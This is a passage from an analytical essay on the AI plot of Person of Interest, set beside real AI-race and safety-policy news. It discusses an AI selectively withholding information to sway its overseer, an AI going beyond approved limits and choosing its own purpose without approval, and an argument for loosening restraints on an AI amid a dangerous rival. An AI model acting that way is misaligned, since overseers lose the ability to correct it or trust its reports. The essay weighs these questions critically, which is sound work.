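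Root disagrees, saying that the team lost any chance of stopping Samaritan when it spared McCourt. All she and the Machine can do is hide seven people, including Finch's team and Greenfield, by installing servers that make Samaritan ignore their new identities. But she claims only that killing McCourt would have given them a chance. If the Machine had not discovered by April that Greer controlled Vigilance, its forecast also left out the most important part of his plan.

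Finch was right not to kill McCourt, but he gave up on the alternatives too easily. He had records of the congressman's trading and could have sent them that night to the financial regulator and every newspaper in Washington. A disgraced chairman would have found it much harder to rush a surveillance bill through Congress. This might have failed too, since Greer was resourceful, but Finch acted as if his only options were to kill McCourt or accept defeat.

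The Machine behaved better than its request suggests. Root agreed with it and had killed for much worse reasons, yet it did not send her to do the killing. It asked the people most likely to refuse and accepted their refusal, even though it no longer answered to Finch.

### Opening the Machine and closing it again

Plageman told io9 during the fourth season that he was interested in what the Machine would have to do to survive a rival like Samaritan. In the fifth season, Finch tries to find out by running small copies of both AIs against each other on a laptop inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The Machine's copy loses more than ten billion times.

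If the fights are independent and the Machine wins each with probability *w*, the chance of losing all *n* of them is (1 − *w*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*nw*) when *w* is small. This falls below 5% when *nw* exceeds 3, so after ten billion straight losses, Finch can be 95% confident that *w* is below three in ten billion.

That figure applies only to the fights on the laptop, where a copy of Samaritan stood in for the real one and neither copy had people to help it. The losses may also have helped train the Machine. Person of Interest Wiki's *return 0* quotes Nolan crediting "all that relentless training" for the Machine's eventual win. If the Machine learned from each defeat, the fights were not independent, and its early record was weak evidence of its later chances.

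Root concludes that the team should let the Machine do more. Finch has made it an open system but decides to close it again, presumably because he fears what it would have to become to win. Their dispute peaks in "The Day the World Went Away" (season 5, episode 10), when Root tells him that his scruples will make them "the most principled corpses in Potter's Field", the cemetery where New York buries its unclaimed dead. She also accuses him of denying the Machine a name and a voice so that he can more easily kill it again, as he killed the 42 prototypes. Finch says he hoped it would choose a name for itself, then locks the system.

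Seconds later, the Machine sends Finch's own number. Earlier that day, he had gone to a café to ask it whether his friends would survive, knowing it couldn't answer. He had once taken Grace there, and Samaritan was watching the places he used to visit. If the Machine had been able to speak, it might have told him to leave.

Before the team splits up, Root tells Finch that she has given the Machine the ability to defend itself. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Day the World Went Away*, this ability works only if he activates it. The restriction is surprising because Root thinks the Machine is wiser than Finch. She has built what she thinks they need but left the decision to him, which may be the greatest respect she ever shows him.

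Samaritan captures Finch, hoping to make him work for it. Root and Shaw rescue him, but Root dies after swerving the car so that a sniper's bullet hits her instead of Finch. The police arrest Finch. When an FBI agent questions him, he looks past the agent at a security camera and tells Samaritan that he is going to kill it. TV Tropes' *Person Of Interest S 05 E 10* quotes him saying that he only has to decide "how many of my own rules I'm willing to break".

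A payphone rings, and the Machine speaks to Finch in Root's voice. He asks whether it can get him out. It cuts the power, which unlocks every door in the building and frees hundreds of prisoners. Reese realises that Finch's number came up because Finch was the perpetrator.

Finch gives the Machine permission, as Root wanted, but he is under arrest and has just lost her. Because the safeguard depended on his consent, it was only as good as his judgement at that moment. His rules were also nearly all or nothing, since they kept the Machine from warning him about a café but allowed it to open a jail hours later. He could have let it warn the team and open doors for them, while still forbidding anything that endangered strangers.

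### The password

In ".exe" (season 5, episode 12), Finch goes to destroy Samaritan with ICE-9, a Defense Department computer virus that he stole from an air base in Texas. The virus will also destroy the Machine. He adds a module to spread it across the internet and a password that somebody has to speak aloud. Then he enters the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, where copper mesh in the walls cuts him off from the Machine.

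Greer catches Finch after he has loaded the virus but before he has said the password. He tells Finch that Samaritan doesn't want to destroy the only other being of its kind and would like the two AIs to work together. Finch answers that nobody can know whether Samaritan cares about human lives, so he will never cede control. Greer concludes that Finch would not have trusted the Machine with the password either, so Finch's death will end the threat. Samaritan seals the room and removes the air, killing Greer, who regards his own death as a worthwhile sacrifice.

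Finch survives because the Machine has again acted through people. It gave Reese and Shaw a number containing the coordinates of Fort Meade and a shelf number in an evidence room there. The shelf holds a wireless modem that once belonged to Edward Snowden, and when they connect it, the Machine can send Finch the door code.

Greer's inference was wrong. When Finch reaches the control room, the Machine tells him that the password has eight letters and the decision is his. He realises that it knew the word all along, as TVmaze's *exe Recap* describes. The word is "Dashwood", the family name in *Sense and Sensibility*. Finch proposed to Grace with a ring hidden in a copy of the novel, according to sunbunny (2016), so a Machine that had studied him for years could easily have guessed the password and spoken it in Root's voice. TV Tropes' *Person Of Interest S 05 E 12* also concludes that the Machine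 could have activated the virus itself.

On the way there, Finch wonders whether he should ever have built the Machine. It shows him what it thinks would have happened if he hadn't, claiming 96.8% certainty, according to The Workprint's *‘Person of Interest’: “.exe” Review*.

| Person | What happened | Without the Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ingram | The government killed him | He is alive and still Finch's partner |
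| Finch | He was injured, and he loved Grace | He is uninjured but never met her |
| Carter | A corrupt policeman killed her | She is alive and has won promotion |
| Fusco | He became an honest detective | He lost his badge and still drinks |
| Shaw | She learned to save people | She still kills for the government |
| Reese | He lost Jessica and saved strangers | He saved Jessica, who rejected him, and he killed himself |
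| Root | She died saving Finch | She kills for Samaritan |

The figure of 96.8% is hard to believe. If it is the probability that all seven fates are correct, and the fates are independent, the Machine would have to be about 99.5% sure of each one. Nobody can check a prediction about a past that did not happen, so Finch also has no way to tell whether the figure is reliable.

The Machine is fairly honest in beginning its simulations with Ingram, whose death Finch regrets most, and admitting that he would have lived. But it saves Samaritan for last. When Finch says that the world without the Machine was "just… different", neither better nor worse, the Machine asks, "Are you sure, Harold?" and shows him Greer and Root serving a Samaritan that rules without opposition. Had Finch known this at the start, he would have seen all the earlier scenes differently.

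The Machine both defers to Finch and tries to persuade him. It tells him that it showed him the simulations to help him decide, and it leaves the last step to him. Mark Watches interprets this as respect, which is plausible. In the off-switch game, a robot asks a human because the answer gives it information, but the Machine can already predict with high certainty what Finch will do, so it can learn very little from his answer. It probably waits because it thinks the decision belongs to him.

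The Machine made a recommendation and waited for Finch's consent, as a doctor does before an operation. But it held back the most alarming fact until he hesitated, which would worry us in a doctor. At least it wasn't trying to save itself, since it was persuading Finch to do something that would destroy it. Nobody knows whether it would have accepted a refusal this time, as it did with McCourt.

The final simulation is also a weaker argument for releasing the virus than it seems. It suggests that Finch was right to build the Machine, because somebody would have built Samaritan anyway. But if such AIs are inevitable, another may appear after the virus destroys both. Greer makes this objection before he dies, and Finch never really answers it. A simulation of the years after the virus would have been more useful to him than one of a past he couldn't change.

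The Machine asks Finch at the beginning whether he has considered all the ramifications. Person of Interest Wiki's *ICE-9 Virus* says that the virus brings down the global banking system, as the Machine predicted. Finch's rule prevented an AI from making this decision, but it left one fugitive to make it for billions of people who knew nothing about it.

### How the war ends

Samaritan survives the virus in a copy on isolated servers at the Federal Reserve in New York. In the last episode, Finch and Reese bluff their way in by claiming that their briefcase holds a nuclear bomb, and infect the copy. Samaritan sends a compressed version of itself to a Russian satellite. Someone has to send a copy of the Machine after it from a rooftop that a missile is about to hit. The Machine sends Finch to the wrong roof, and Reese dies sending the copy, which destroys Samaritan in orbit.

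A week later, the world is recovering and Finch has gone back to Grace. Shaw tracks down the sniper who shot Root. He tells her that the people who taught her to value life would not want her to kill him. She agrees, but says they are all dead, and kills him. The surviving copy of the Machine then downloads itself into the computers in the subway station and calls her. It chooses its own purpose and agent without an Admin's approval, and the series treats this as a happy ending.

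Nussbaum finds the ending a little too neat because it seems to bring AI back under control. That is true of Samaritan, but the Machine ends the story with more freedom than Finch ever meant to give it.

### Did events prove Root right?

Root believed that Finch should have killed McCourt and let the Machine fight. Samaritan came online after he spared McCourt, and the team began to win only after he let the Machine fight. This partly supports her view, though nobody saw what would have happened if Finch had listened sooner.

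Person of Interest is not evidence about real AI. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained why treating fiction as evidence is a mistake. A novelist chooses events because they make a good story, but readers can come to treat them like real cases they remember. Each detail that makes a story more vivid also makes it less likely, since it is one more thing that would have to happen.

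Samaritan's activation is almost no evidence of whether refusing to kill McCourt was right. The writers needed Samaritan as the main enemy for two seasons, so this outcome was about equally likely whether the refusal was wise or a terrible mistake. The revelation that Greer created Vigilance supports Finch's side, but according to the wiki, that was Nolan's idea, and it proves no more than Root's claim does.

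A story can still make an argument that people can test outside the story. Root's best argument is that restraint may be dangerous when a rival shows none. Whether it is depends on how likely the rival is to win and how bad that would be.

### Restraint among rivals

In his interview with Maass, Plageman compared the race to build AI to the Manhattan Project, but noted that Silicon Valley billionaires were now competing alongside governments. Suppose Finch is in such a race, and a free Machine has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a restrained one has a 2% chance. Restraint also raises the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. The total risk then depends on how dangerous the rival is.

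| | Rival with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe | Rival with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Finch frees the Machine | 31% | 10% |
| Finch restrains the Machine | 48.8% | 6.8% |

If the rival is like Samaritan, restraint makes a catastrophe more likely, as Root says. Restraint raises Samaritan's chance of winning, and with these figures it would be worthwhile only if that chance stayed below about 37%. But if the rival is no more dangerous than an unrestrained Machine, restraint lowers the total risk however much it reduces Finch's chance of winning. Root's argument depends on the rival being much worse than that. She has good reason to think it is, but people in a race tend to believe this about their competitors whether or not it is true, as Greer did about the Machine's side.

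Anthropic faced a milder version of this choice. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles Root's, since a careful company that stops may let a less careful one take the lead. The argument is weaker here than in the story because no rival company is known to be as dangerous as Samaritan.

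Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint again in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Coordination is harder, since a company that slows down alone faces the disadvantage Root described. Evaluators could help by letting rivals check one another's promises. Finch had no such check when Greer offered him an alliance with Samaritan, and he refused partly because he could not know what Samaritan cared about.

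Companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two days later, Google announced a new frontier model, though with restricted access at first. On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.
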